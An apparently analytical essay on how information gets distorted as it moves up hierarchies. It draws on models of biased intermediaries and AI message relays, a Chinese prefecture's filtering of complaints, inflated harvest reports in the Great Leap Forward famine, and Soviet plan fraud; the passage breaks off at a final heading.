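In the grant example, suppose a deputy knows nothing about the district except the manager's report of "low," "middling" or "high," and wants the grant to be $1 million above the need. On hearing "low," the deputy expects a need of $1 million and would like a grant of $2 million. Reporting "low" brings $1 million, which is closer to that than the $4.5 million "middling" would bring, so the deputy passes the message on unchanged and the minister loses nothing by having the deputy in between.

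A deputy who hears "low" and wants $2 million extra would prefer $3 million, which is closer to $4.5 million than to $1 million. The deputy would therefore report "middling," and the minister could no longer tell "low" from "middling." If everyone follows a fixed rule about what to say, only two messages can remain, with a cut-off at $6 million. The typical error rises from $1.9 million to $2.3 million.

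A frugal deputy does the same damage. One who wants the grant to be $2 million below the need would turn "middling" into "low," again leaving only two messages. So a minister can't correct for an eager district manager by having a frugal deputy handle the reports. With fixed rules, a deputy can merge messages but can't make them more precise, since the deputy knows only what the district manager sent. But in other models that Sinchaisri and Wang cite, adding noise or filtering messages can improve communication.

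Strategic losses therefore needn't build up as Williamson's model suggests, with the same share of information lost at each step. A chain of several deputies with mild biases may lose nothing beyond what the first report left out, while one deputy with a strong bias can make a whole category of reports useless. A leader couldn't tell which kind of chain they have by counting its levels.

### What one Chinese prefecture left out

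Researchers can rarely measure what officials leave out of their reports, because researchers usually have either the original information or the reports that reached the top, but not both. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) uses both. In December 2014, someone leaked the emails of the Communist Party's propaganda department in a Chinese prefecture, the level of government between a province and its counties. The department collected online complaints and wrote reports about them, sending some reports to the province and keeping others for internal circulation.

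Between January and November 2014 the department identified 1,412 complaints, not counting exact duplicates, and sent 590 of them, or 42 percent, to the province. Pan and Chen recorded whether each complaint accused officials of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or violence, and which level of government it accused. They also identified six counties where at least one of the prefecture's 14 top leaders had been born or had worked.

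| Whom the complaint accused | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture itself | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to its leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Counties without such ties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

The department's incentives fit this pattern. The prefecture's top leaders controlled promotions in the department, and the province controlled those leaders' promotions. A complaint about a county without ties did not embarrass anyone who had power over the person writing the report.

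Pan and Chen also tested more innocent explanations. Their regression controlled for how common the issue was, how many people it affected, how negative the complaint sounded, whether it came from personal experience, and whether the province would have to deal with it. Complaints about the prefecture's own wrongdoing were still 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up. For wrongdoing in counties, ties to the leaders lowered the chance by 11 points, but that result is much less certain because it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

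The department was 46 points less likely to forward complaints about groups than complaints about one person or household, though almost all the complaints concerned groups. It was 51 points more likely to forward the most positively worded complaints than the most negative. If it had only been saving its superiors time, it should have favored serious complaints that affected many people. The general assessments were also mild. Only 20 of the 653 monitoring reports in the archive rated public sentiment as negative, and each of those softened the rating with a phrase such as "tending toward the negative."

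The department did this mainly by omission, and it had little need to lie. Officials who send regular, accurate reports about some complaints have followed the letter of the rules, so a superior may find it harder to punish them than officials who invent figures. About 84 percent of the unreported complaints were on websites that the prefecture had no authority to censor. The province could have read them there, but Pan and Chen infer that it wasn't making the effort. Because the province could have checked, the reports weren't cheap talk in the strict sense.

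The evidence covers one prefecture in one year, and the emails don't show what officials told the province by phone or in person. The department also didn't investigate whether complaints were true, so some of those it held back may have been false. Even so, a shortage of space doesn't easily explain the difference between counties. The department sent up a complaint alleging that a county police chief had used torture to extract confessions, but held back one alleging that about ten officers in a different county had beaten citizens outside a conference on social stability.

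### When passing things up is a nuisance

People also hold information back when they have nothing to hide. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) studied a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. In 2006 the company invited all of them to submit ideas for improving its products and processes. A middle manager read each one and decided whether it was relevant locally, to the wider business, to both or to neither. Ideas for the wider business went up to more senior managers, while the middle manager and local colleagues handled the local ones.

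The analysis covers 9,765 ideas and controls for each idea's subject and length, and for the ages, careers and similarities of the people involved. Middle managers passed up fewer ideas in business units with more hierarchy above them. One more manager at a unit's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10 percent fewer ideas from below. The same managers showed no such reluctance with local ideas, which they didn't have to send to a superior.

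This goes against the economic prediction that managers will pass more proposals upward when a superior will recheck their choices. But the company had only three business units, so the study compares three degrees of hierarchy, and the units may have differed in other ways. The number of words in a proposal is also a crude measure of its quality. The 10 percent figure is best read as a sign of the effect's direction, not its size.

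To find the reason, researchers ran a laboratory experiment in which sixty students played middle managers. Each round, the students received ten ideas, five of them worth pursuing. They could pay to learn more about an idea's quality, and had enough money to be certain about six. They then chose which ideas to send up, either to a single simulated superior or to the first of two. Everyone's pay rose when the organization made fewer mistakes, so no student had a reason to hide a good idea.

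After 20 rounds, the rules changed for two of the three groups. One group now lost 400 units of experimental money in any round when they passed a bad idea upward, to represent blame. Another paid 200 units for every idea they passed upward, good or bad, to represent the time a manager spends answering questions about it. Under the original rules, adding a second superior made no clear difference. The threat of blame reduced the effect of adding a second superior by about a quarter of an idea per round, and the flat charge reduced it by just over two ideas.

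The experiment shows that people with no secret to protect will hold back good ideas if the charge for sending them is high enough. A leader who promises not to punish bad news may still not hear it if every warning leads to meetings and paperwork. But the experiment doesn't show that nuisance matters more than fear in real offices, because the experimenters chose the size of both charges, and a careful student could avoid the penalty for bad ideas but not the flat charge.

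### AI assistants that relay reports

Even an AI assistant that reads reports perfectly can work only with what people put in them. In the grant example, a manager who needs $8 million and one who needs $14 million both report "high," so no analysis of the wording can tell them apart. Sinchaisri and Wang likewise point out that when an assistant carries messages between employees, accurate processing can't recover private information that a worker chose not to communicate.

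Their paper presents a mathematical model and uses no data from real workplaces. In the model, two workers, who could be regional managers, each know whether local conditions call for more activity or less. Each also privately wants a stronger or weaker response than headquarters does. The assistant has the forecast for the whole project. It first shares some information about the forecast with both managers, then collects a report from each and forwards both reports unchanged. Each manager then chooses an action, and does worse if it differs from the one they prefer or from the other manager's.

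A more precise forecast helps managers plan, but it can also make them less truthful about their preferences. Suppose headquarters wants a region to expand by 5 percent. A cautious manager would prefer 1 percent and an eager one 9 percent. A second manager wants to stay roughly in step with the first but must also respond to local conditions, which are equally likely to call for growth or cuts. If staying in step matters as much as following one's own preference, the model implies that the second manager will on average move by one third of what the first is believed to want.

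A cautious manager who wants a response of 1 percent gets an average of about 0.3 percent by reporting honestly. Pretending to be eager would bring 3 percent, which is further from 1 percent, so the manager does better by being honest. If the forecast calls for 10 percent, the cautious manager wants 6 percent. Honesty then brings an average of 2 percent, while pretending to be eager brings about 4.7 percent. The cautious manager now does better by exaggerating, so the other manager can no longer trust a report of eagerness.

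The firm can sometimes keep managers honest by telling them less. If the forecast calls for 5 percent nine times in ten and 10 percent otherwise, managers who aren't told the forecast plan for 5.5 percent. At that figure, a cautious manager still does best to be honest. However, the managers will then plan for 5.5 percent even when the right figure is 10.

In this example the forecast makes managers' reports unreliable only when they describe their own preferences. Both types of manager agree with headquarters on whether to expand or cut, so they can still report local conditions truthfully. In other cases an early forecast can make factual reports unreliable too, and Sinchaisri and Wang find that releasing it after the reports come in can then keep managers honest. Hanson similarly advises managers to hold back their opinions, but for a different reason, since the managers here want to influence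 each other and nobody is grading them.

If it matters a great deal that the managers act alike, the firm does best to reveal the whole forecast rather than withhold it, and to settle for factual reports, because a manager who learns what the other privately wants will make concessions that the firm doesn't want. In the numerical examples where managers agreed with headquarters on the direction, full disclosure at the start captured most of the available gains. A policy that is best for the firm can leave both managers worse off than talking directly without the forecast would, so they may refuse to use the assistant.

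None of the baseline results depends on the intermediary being an AI. A human coordinator with the same information, who could commit to the same rules, would get the same results. So would managers who received the same forecast and wrote to each other directly. The model also covers reports between colleagues, so applying it to reports to a leader extends it beyond the case it covers.

AI may make more difference to what subordinates can find out about their readers. An analyst whose assistant can search a manager's old memos and meeting notes could ask what the manager is likely to think and get an answer in seconds. In the example of the late project, halving the error in the analyst's hint about the manager's view moved the report from 7 weeks to 5.2, when the analyst's own evidence pointed to 10. That AI would have this effect is an inference from Prendergast's model, and the effect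 is separate from an assistant's own tendency to agree with its user.

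## Inflated harvests in China, 1958 to 1961

During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials reported harvests that did not exist, whereas the propaganda department in the leaked emails mostly left out complaints. The Leap, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize China rapidly while merging its farms into large collectives, began in 1958 and led to a famine that lasted until 1961. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million people, most of them in the countryside.

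### From the commune to Beijing

In 1958, according to *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001), the government combined China's farm cooperatives into 26,500 people's communes, each with thousands of households. Local officials' yield reports went up level by level to the provinces and then to the national leadership in Beijing.

The central government had almost no way to check the reported harvests. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, explain that the National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices and relied on local bureaus, which local leaders controlled. Its former director, Xue Muqiao, advised the heads of provincial bureaus to report whatever farm figures would please their leaders and to keep the true ones in case Beijing asked for them later. The state had closed private grain markets in 1953, so rising prices could not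 signal a shortage. Newspapers celebrated record yields, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw.

Officials knew what Mao wanted to hear. In early 1958 Mao attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, for being too cautious, and both had to confess their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, who supported Mao, rose to the Politburo.

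That summer, officials began announcing record yields, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. On June 8, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tons per hectare. China's average grain yield the year before was about 1.5 tons. Wheat claims from other provinces reached 38 tons by the end of June and 64 tons in September. The claimed rice record rose from 24 tons in Fujian on July 12 to about 450 tons per hectare in Guangdong by September 5, or 45 kilograms per square meter.

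Provinces also exaggerated their harvests. Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later corrected figures, and all 22 had reported too much. Shandong claimed 50 million tons but had harvested 12.3 million, an exaggeration of 308 percent. Sichuan reported twice its actual harvest. Jilin, where industry mattered more than grain, exaggerated by only 13 percent.

The corrected figure for Hunan, 24.6 million tons, looks wrong because it is larger than any provincial harvest in the paper's data for 1954 to 1966. The other 21 provinces reported 372 million tons and harvested 161 million, so on average they overstated their harvests by a factor of 2.3.

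The evidence that provinces were competing is that each record was soon beaten by a higher one elsewhere. Fan and colleagues don't test whether one province's claim raised its neighbor's. But Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu all reported exactly 22.5 million tons (45 billion jin, a round number in the unit officials used), although their real harvests ranged from 8.4 to 11.1 million tons. They may have been matching one another or repeating a target, but it is unlikely that all four reached that figure by adding up their counties' reports.

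### What happened to the grain

An and colleagues cite figures for Guangshan county, in Henan, from a history of the famine by the journalist Jasper Becker. Officials there reported a harvest of 239,280 tons when the real one was 88,392, and they set the grain levy at 75,500 tons. The levy was 32 percent of the reported harvest but 85 percent of the real one.

Officials collected only 62,500 tons, then launched a brutal "anti-hiding campaign" to find the rest. The county had about 26,000 tons left. A levy of 32 percent of the real harvest would have left the county about 60,000 tons.

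The forecast for China's 1958 national harvest was 525 million tons, and the first official estimate was 375 million. The government cut the estimate to 250 million in August 1959 and to 200 million in 1979.

Central leaders knew that some of the reports were inflated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the harvest would be 425 million tons after allowing for local exaggeration, and 375 million in the worst case. Tan corrected for false reports, as the manager in Prendergast's model of yes-men can, but his correction was far too small.

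Dividing every report by 2.3, the right average correction, would still have left large errors. The center would have credited Shandong with almost 22 million tons, nearly 10 million more than it had, and Jilin with 2.6 million, half its real harvest. It would then have taken too much grain from Shandong because Shandong had exaggerated more than the rest.

The government believed that China had more grain than it could store, so it moved land and people to other uses. The area sown with grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. The farm workforce shrank by 38 million people in one year. The state collected 46 million tons of grain in 1957 and 64 million in 1959, although the 1959 harvest was 15 percent smaller than the 1958 harvest. Net grain exports in 1959 were 4.16 million tons, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s.

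### What the center and the provinces seemed to know

Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about one million people in 1958, 4.1 million in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. The central government began systematic relief only in 1961. Fan and colleagues argue that for the first two years, provincial officials knew how bad the famine was but the central government didn't.

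Nobody recorded what the central and provincial governments believed about the famine, so Fan and colleagues infer it from what each did with the grain it controlled. The central government decided how much grain to move out of each province. From 1958, provincial governments decided how much of the grain they had collected to return to hungry villages. If both knew about the famine, the hardest-hit provinces should have sent less grain away and returned more to their villages.

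The data cover 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966. The equation for province i in year t is

yᵢₜ = Σₛ βₛ (famineᵢₜ × Iₛ) + γXᵢₜ + μᵢ + λₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is one of three uses of grain (sent out of the province, returned to villages or kept in store), compared with its 1955–57 average. Iₛ is 1 in year s and 0 in other years, so each year has its own β, which measures how strongly that use of grain responded to the famine. X includes population, urbanization, rainfall and the amount of grain the state collected. μ removes lasting differences between provinces, λ removes changes that affected all provinces in the same year, and ε is the remaining error.

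Fan and colleagues measure the famine in four ways: the drop in a province's harvest, its excess death rate, the number of people born there in each year who were still alive in 1990, and child deaths that women reported in a 1988 survey. The table uses the harvest measure and gives the change in tons for every 100 tons by which a province's harvest fell. The first column of results comes from comparing provinces without including the other variables. An asterisk marks estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

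| Year | Grain the state collected | Grain the center moved out | Grain returned to villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −24 | −28 | +22 |
| 1955 | −25 | −2* | −2* |
| 1956 | −26 | −29 | +26 |
| 1957 | −26 | −15* | +4* |
| 1958 | −31 | −3* | +13 |
| 1959 | +8* | +4* | +15 |
| 1960 | −3* | −4* | +11 |
| 1961 | −17 | −12 | +5 |
| 1962 | −23 | −18 | 0* |

After the floods of 1954 and 1956, the central government took much less grain from provinces that had lost their crops. It did not do this in 1959 and 1960, but the provinces were already returning more grain to their villages. Stocks in local granaries also fell most where harvests had dropped most. Officials often released this grain without telling the central government, as Li Xiannian, the vice premier for economic planning, later acknowledged. They returned only 11 to 15 tons for every 100 tons lost, perhaps because a larger release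 would have been harder to hide.

The results are less clear with the other measures of famine. When famine is measured by official death rates, the increase in grain returned to villages in 1959 is only weakly significant, and it loses significance when the equation includes the province's share of Communist Party members. Provinces with higher official death rates were already sending out more grain in 1957, before the false harvest reports. Fan and colleagues call the paper a preliminary draft.

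Fan and colleagues' strongest assumption is that the central government would have helped if it had known. A leadership that knew about the deaths but put industry and exports first would have moved grain in the same way. They respond that peasants were the party's base, that Mao knew famines had brought down dynasties, and that the government reversed its policies once the scale of the famine was clear. These are reasonable arguments about motive, but they can't be tested with the grain data.

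The center also had some warning. A few local officials reported shortages in 1959. The center told them to solve the problem themselves, and some months later they reported that it was under control, although it had become worse. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, sent Mao a long letter that criticized the Leap and the false yields but didn't mention famine. Mao removed Peng from office, which gave other officials another reason to keep quiet.

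In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of this on October 24, 1960. He then sent colleagues to the provinces and asked his guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province in 1961 before he understood how wrong the figures were. The central leadership seems to have known the reports were unreliable and to have done little to find out how unreliable until late 1960.

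### Whether the quotas were too rigid

Meng, Qian and Yared calculate in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010) that China's 1959 harvest was almost three times what the population needed to survive. In the final version, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015), they look at the countryside alone. They find that after the state had taken its share of the harvest, rural areas still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, compared with the 804 needed to stay alive and the 1,871 needed for heavy work and healthy growth in children.

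The figure of 804 is an average that includes infants and the elderly, and it is based on little evidence about starvation. By the higher standard, the surplus was only 24 percent. Even that would have been enough if everyone had received an equal share, so some places must have had far less than the average.

Meng and colleagues find no clear link between a province's harvest per person and its death rate in ordinary years, but during the famine the more productive provinces had higher death rates. They attribute this to quotas that the government set before the harvest and couldn't easily change afterwards.

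They illustrate the problem with two rural regions and a city that each need 100 tons of food. In a normal year, region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. One year in five, both grow 20 percent less. The government wants each place to have the same amount on average, about 134 tons, so it takes a fixed quota of 106 tons from A and 29 from B. In a bad year, A grows 200 tons and keeps 94, while B grows 136 and keeps 107. The total of 336 tons is enough for all three places, but A, which has the better land, is left 6 tons short.

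To estimate how many deaths this caused, Meng and colleagues assume that officials took a province's harvest per person from two years earlier and projected it forward two years at the average growth rate of the three preceding years. Death rates were roughly level where the real harvest matched or exceeded this projection, and higher where it fell well short. By this calculation, rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths.

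Fan and colleagues object that the state had previously collected less grain when harvests fell. The table supports them, but the reductions covered only part of the loss. In 1954 the state collected 24 tons less for every 100 tons a province lost, so the province had to absorb the other 76. Rigid quotas can therefore explain why productive provinces suffered more, and false reports can explain why even the usual partial reduction disappeared in 1959.

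The two papers also disagree about how officials set the quotas. According to Meng and colleagues, officials in practice based them on harvests from two or more years before. Fan and colleagues say the rule changed in 1958, and quotas then followed the estimated harvest for the coming year. If Fan and colleagues are right, the inflated claims directly raised the amount the state took. Under the older rule, the 1958 claims would have had their main effect later.

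In Meng and colleagues' account, exaggeration made rigid quotas worse, and a flexible system would have corrected the quotas after the harvest. Such a correction would have required knowing the true size of the harvest. In Guangshan, a levy that adjusted promptly to the inflated harvest reports would have gone up.

How much a province exaggerated its harvests is also a poor guide to how much it suffered. Sichuan and Guizhou were among the three worst-hit provinces. Yunnan, Guangdong and Hebei all exaggerated more than either, but Fan and colleagues do not list them among the nine most severely affected. Career pressure may have mattered in other ways. Meng and colleagues cite an estimate by Kung and Chen that political radicalism, by increasing the amount of grain the state took, explains about 16 percent of the deaths.

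### Why the harvest itself fell

An and colleagues ask why there was less grain in the first place. In their model, a farm worker's strength this year is a fraction of last year's strength plus what the worker has eaten since, and output depends on that strength:

hₜ = δhₜ₋₁ + cₜ  
output per worker = a × f(hₜ)

Here h is strength, c is food, δ is the share of strength that lasts from one year to the next, and a is the productivity of farming. In one simulation, planners expect collective farms to raise productivity by 40 percent, but it drops by 5 percent. Because of this mistake, they move workers into industry and take too much grain. A year later they know the truth and send workers back, but the harvest falls to its lowest point because the people in the fields are underfed. The collapse is deeper and longer if the planners take another year to change course.

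The paper then uses data from 25 provinces for 1954 to 1977 to divide the real decline in output among its causes. It attributes 52 percent to excessive collection of grain, 29 percent to moving labor and land out of farming, 18 percent to communal dining halls that wasted food, and 16 percent to the weather. Extra machinery and fertilizer offset 16 percent. The 2005 version, Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward*, puts the combined share of the first two causes at 61 percent, down from 80. These are shares of the fall in output, so they can't be added to the shares of deaths that Meng and colleagues estimate.

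False reports have no share of their own in this breakdown because their effect came through the two policies at the top of the list. The reports were at first a result of the planners' faith in collective farming, which encouraged officials to claim miracles. The claims then seemed to confirm that faith, and the government moved more workers and took more grain than it might otherwise have done. A breakdown of the harvest can measure the effect of those decisions, but it can't show how many of them Mao would have made with honest figures.

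### Corrected figures that may still be wrong

All three accounts depend on statistics that officials later revised. An and colleagues suspect that the final figure of 200 million tons for 1958 is closer to a guess than an estimate. The 15 percent fall in 1959 is measured from that figure. If the 1958 harvest was 190 million tons, the fall was 10.5 percent, which leaves a smaller collapse to explain.

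The secret releases of grain are a particular difficulty for the study by Fan and colleagues. If the records still leave out some of the grain that officials sent to the villages, the provinces released more than the table suggests. An and colleagues rely partly on a survey, conducted decades later, that rated each province's weather from 1 to 5.

Meng and colleagues go furthest to avoid the official figures. They estimate how weather, soil, land and rural population affect the harvest in ordinary years, then apply the result to the famine years. Exaggerated county reports don't affect these estimates, but the method also misses grain that rotted because the harvesters were making steel. They therefore checked their estimates against the corrected official harvests, which gave a similar share of deaths, 40 to 43 percent. They also used the number of people born in each county who were still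 alive in 1990, which officials in 1959 could not have falsified. Within provinces too, counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors from the famine years.

### How a contest inflates reports

Before the Great Leap Forward, local leaders had often underreported grain harvests to keep food in the village and the next target low. Once Mao's wishes were clear and careers depended on meeting them, officials exaggerated instead. The same people can start misreporting in the opposite direction once they know what their leader wants.

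Rivalry between counties helps explain the size of the inflated harvest reports. Suppose ten counties each harvest 100,000 tons, and the province praises the three highest reports and investigates the three lowest. If the others are honest, a county gains by reporting 110,000. Once they all do that, 110,000 is only average, and a county that reports the truth invites an investigation. Honesty becomes more dangerous with each round of reports, and the figures can exceed what the leader first hoped for. An analyst who wants to match a manager's opinion, by contrast, has no reason to go beyond it.

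An independent measurement of the harvest could stop this inflation, and in a sense the levy provided one. Inflated reports had consequences, because the state took grain according to the harvest a county claimed, and a county that claimed too much couldn't deliver. But the villagers suffered those consequences. When Guangshan's levy came up 13,000 tons short, the same officials who had invented the harvest explained the shortfall, and they blamed the peasants.

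## False output reports in the Soviet Union

A Soviet factory that reported goods it hadn't made usually had a customer waiting for them. Russians called this output *pripiski*, or "add-ons," because managers added it to their reports. In *pripiski (plan fraud)*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2016) gives the example of a plant that has to make 100 tons of steel, reports 100 and delivers 70. The customer is 30 tons short and may miss its own target. Unlike the villagers in Guangshan, who had no way to challenge a false harvest report, a steel customer could complain to the authorities, so the plant's manager had to persuade the customer to keep quiet.

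### The bonus at 100 percent

Soviet planners set output targets for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. A factory's target was usually a value in rubles at fixed prices, and a farm's was a weight or volume. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) reports that a director who missed the monthly output target by 1 percent lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent.

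Suppose a director earns 1,000 rubles a month, plus a bonus of 300 for meeting a target of 1,000 tons. If the factory makes 990 tons, the director can get the bonus by inventing ten more, or 30 rubles per false ton. If it makes 700, the director has to invent 300 tons for the same bonus, or one ruble per false ton, and is much more likely to be caught. Directors are therefore most tempted to inflate output when they fall just short of the target.

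A director whose factory produced well above the target had a reason to hide output, because planners tended to raise the target after a good year, a practice economists call the ratchet. Suppose the director also gets 20 rubles for each percent above a target of 1,000 tons a month, and the factory makes 1,080 tons a month for a year. By reporting all of it, the director earns an extra 160 rubles a month. But if planners then raise the target to 1,080 and output slips back to 1,030, the director loses the 300-ruble bonus for meeting the target every month of the following year. Reporting 1,010 and hiding the rest is safer, and the hidden output can also cover a shortfall in a bad month.

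The false claims that Harrison found fit this reasoning. In the 16 cases that record how much output was claimed, the lowest claim was exactly 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent. Harrison found only five cases of managers using hidden reserves, one of them at a farm in Uzbekistan that used undeclared fields to inflate its cotton yield. He suspects there are so few because the method generally worked. All five came to light when insiders reported managers who had also broken other rules.

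### Cases from the archives

Before the Soviet archives opened, Western researchers had to rely on emigrants' memories and a censored press. Most concluded that managers often told small lies but rarely risked big ones. Harrison later used two sets of secret records.

One set of records came from the courts. In July 1946 the government secretly ordered prosecutors to crack down on false output reports (pripiski), and 160 trials followed between October 1946 and June 1947. Officials sent summaries of 59 of these trials, with 163 defendants, to Moscow. The other set came from the party control commission, which investigated wrongdoing by Communist Party members. Its files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 cases of alleged plan fraud. Investigators found 88 proven, involving 454 people.

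The lies were large. False output averaged 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases, although percentages are available for only 10 trials and 29 party cases. The average loss to the state was about 124,000 rubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the party cases. Over the same period, the average monthly wage rose from about 570 rubles to 1,000. A few enormous frauds raise the average losses, and the medians were 20,000 and 329,000 rubles respectively.

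The records can't show what a typical false report looked like, because investigators probably noticed and selected the serious ones. To estimate how many minor frauds they missed, Harrison uses surveys of scientists, in which 2 percent admitted fabricating data and 34 percent admitted lesser malpractice. If Soviet managers behaved similarly, and a third of serious frauds were discovered, the files would contain about one in every thousand minor frauds. The estimate is rough because it depends on an analogy between scientists and factory directors.

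The average trial had almost three defendants. In the average party case, five people shared the guilt, and in the largest, 76 did. The table shows where the accused worked.

| Position of the accused | Trials | Party cases |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise that made the false report | 135 | 306 |
| Party committee inside that enterprise | 0 | 18 |
| Local party, local government or ministry above it | 9 | 92 |
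| Customer | 19 | 38 |
| Total | 163 | 454 |

Harrison argues that groups of three to five people were best at avoiding detection, because smaller groups lacked people in the right positions to back up the story and larger ones were more likely to include someone who would talk. He bases this on a shortage of mid-sized groups among the cases that came to light. The evidence is weak because his counts by group size cover only 48 of the 59 trials, and 34 of the party cases involved three to five people, not many fewer than the 39 that involved one or two.

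### Why superiors joined in

Superiors made up a fifth of the accused in the party cases. They had targets too, and their results were the sum of their subordinates' results. Suppose a district has ten farms, each with a target of 100 tons of potatoes. Nine deliver 100 tons and one delivers 70. If the district secretary reports this truthfully, the total is 970 tons and the district misses its target of 1,000. If the secretary accepts a false report of 100 tons from the tenth farm, both the farm and the district appear to meet their targets. The province then has the same reason not to question the district's report.

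On August 31, 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, reported to Moscow that it had met its August plan. It didn't complete that plan until September 15. By the end of September, 44 percent of that month's plan was still unfinished. The provincial party secretary knew, and told the factory's director to finish the work by October 5. On October 2 the factory reported that it had completed 100.3 percent of the September plan. Four days later the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they hadn't earned the prize and began to grumble, which is probably how the scheme came to light.

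Customers could also gain from a false report. In November 1960, officials in Ovruch, a district in western Ukraine, were short of potatoes for the industrial east. The republic's government had allowed farms to meet the plan with certificates promising potatoes in spring. Ovruch's farms sold 2,000 tons this way at 340 rubles a ton, but had none to deliver when spring came. Under the agreement, they bought the missing potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. The farms had met their sales target, and the state purchasing office could show that it had bought and resold 2,000 tons at the planned profit. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and people in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

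Soviet managers officially faced many inspectors. Allen, in *The Validity of Soviet Economic Statistics*, a declassified CIA article, lists the chief accountant, the head of quality control, the party secretary and a secret police officer inside each plant, and the State Bank and two ministries outside it. Allen points out that the party, not the factory, paid the party secretary's salary. But this did not make the secretary independent of the factory's results, because the secretary gained prestige when the factory met its plan and could lose prestige when it failed.

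Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *The Data*, borrow the phrase "web of mutual involvement" for the ties between factory directors and the officials who were supposed to control them. In one extreme case they cite, a clerk who weighed and recorded coal was paid by the recorded ton. Railroads had little reason to correct exaggerated weights either, because their superiors judged them by the volume of freight they carried.

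More layers of checking didn't solve this problem. Until 1957, five separate hierarchies could compare totals at almost every level, but none directly checked the figures a factory first submitted. Statistical offices had ten to fifteen days to process each batch of reports, and as late as 1953 only 3 to 4 percent of their staff had electric calculating machines. They could find addition errors but had little time to visit warehouses. From 1930 to 1948, the statistical service was also part of the State Planning Commission, so the people who wrote the plans also oversaw the figures on how well they had worked.

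Even the country's leader could have a stake in a false figure. In December 1958 Nikita Khrushchev began a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Ryazan province, promised very large increases. Khrushchev praised him in public, and other provinces made similar promises, as Chinese provinces were doing with grain. Officials slaughtered breeding stock, recorded future deliveries as complete, and passed the same meat between provinces so that each could count it.

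The party control commission later apologized for not telling the party leadership about warnings it had received of false farm reports. The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself. Khrushchev's colleagues still held the affair against him when they removed him in 1964.

### Who went to prison

During the crackdown of 1946 and 1947, courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people they tried, usually sent them to prison, and sentenced four to death. They treated collusion as an offense in itself. Harrison estimates that, for frauds of similar size, each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence and a year to the ringleader's.

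Even so, the campaign was tiny by Soviet standards. Courts sentenced more than 5,000 people for bribery in 1947, and in 1948 they gave more than 300,000 people at least six years for theft. Superiors made up only 6 percent of the defendants tried for pripiski, compared with 20 percent of the accused in the party cases. This gap fits other signs that prosecutors protected senior officials, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the two sets of cases cover different frauds.

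In ordinary years, most offenders the party investigated kept their careers. Four out of five party cases ended with a transfer to another post or something milder, such as a reprimand. Investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the fraud or the number of people involved.

Superiors had reasons to be lenient with managers who lied. Experienced managers were valuable, and it was often unclear whether they had lied for personal gain or to keep production going. Punishing a manager for missing an impossible target could also mean admitting that the target was impossible. Harrison argues that in Ryazan the lies were better than meeting the plan honestly, which would have meant killing even more of the animals needed for later years. But people who expected leniency had little reason to stop lying, and those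 who reported them could normally expect retaliation from colleagues or bosses, according to research Harrison cites.

### Cotton in Uzbekistan

The largest known case came later, in the republic of Uzbekistan, the Soviet Union's main source of cotton. From 1976, planners wanted six million tons of raw cotton a year. Cucciolla (2017), in *The crisis of Soviet power in Central Asia*, explains that the political survival of the republic's leaders came to depend on meeting this target. Sharaf Rashidov, who led the republic's Communist Party from 1959 to 1983, needed Moscow's trust, and Moscow relied on him for cotton and loyalty.

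According to historical research summarized in *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017), the state paid for 270,000 to 340,000 tons of nonexistent cotton every year. Between 1976 and 1983, the fraud cost almost four billion rubles. If the missing tonnage refers to raw cotton, as the target does, it was about 5 percent of the annual plan. That is much less than the average fraud in Harrison's files, and planners could easily have mistaken it for ordinary variation in the harvest.

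Investigations began in 1983 and officially involved more than 20,000 people. By January 1985 the authorities had removed 10 of the republic's 13 provincial party leaders and 260 city and district secretaries. The scandal also reached Moscow. In 1988 a court sentenced Yuri Churbanov, a former first deputy interior minister and the son-in-law of the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, to 12 years in prison.

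The number of people caught up in the investigation doesn't reliably show how many took part in the fraud. Only some of the corruption that investigators uncovered concerned cotton. In 1989 the Soviet Union's deputy general prosecutor accused the two best-known investigators, Telman Gdlian and Nikolai Ivanov, of extorting confessions, including by torture. A commission set up that year reviewed more than 40,000 documents and worked with the republic's supreme court to clear almost 3,500 prisoners. Uzbekistan's leaders later described the affair as repression by Moscow. The abuses cast doubt on many convictions, but they don't show that the missing cotton was ever grown.

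### Whether the statistics were still usable

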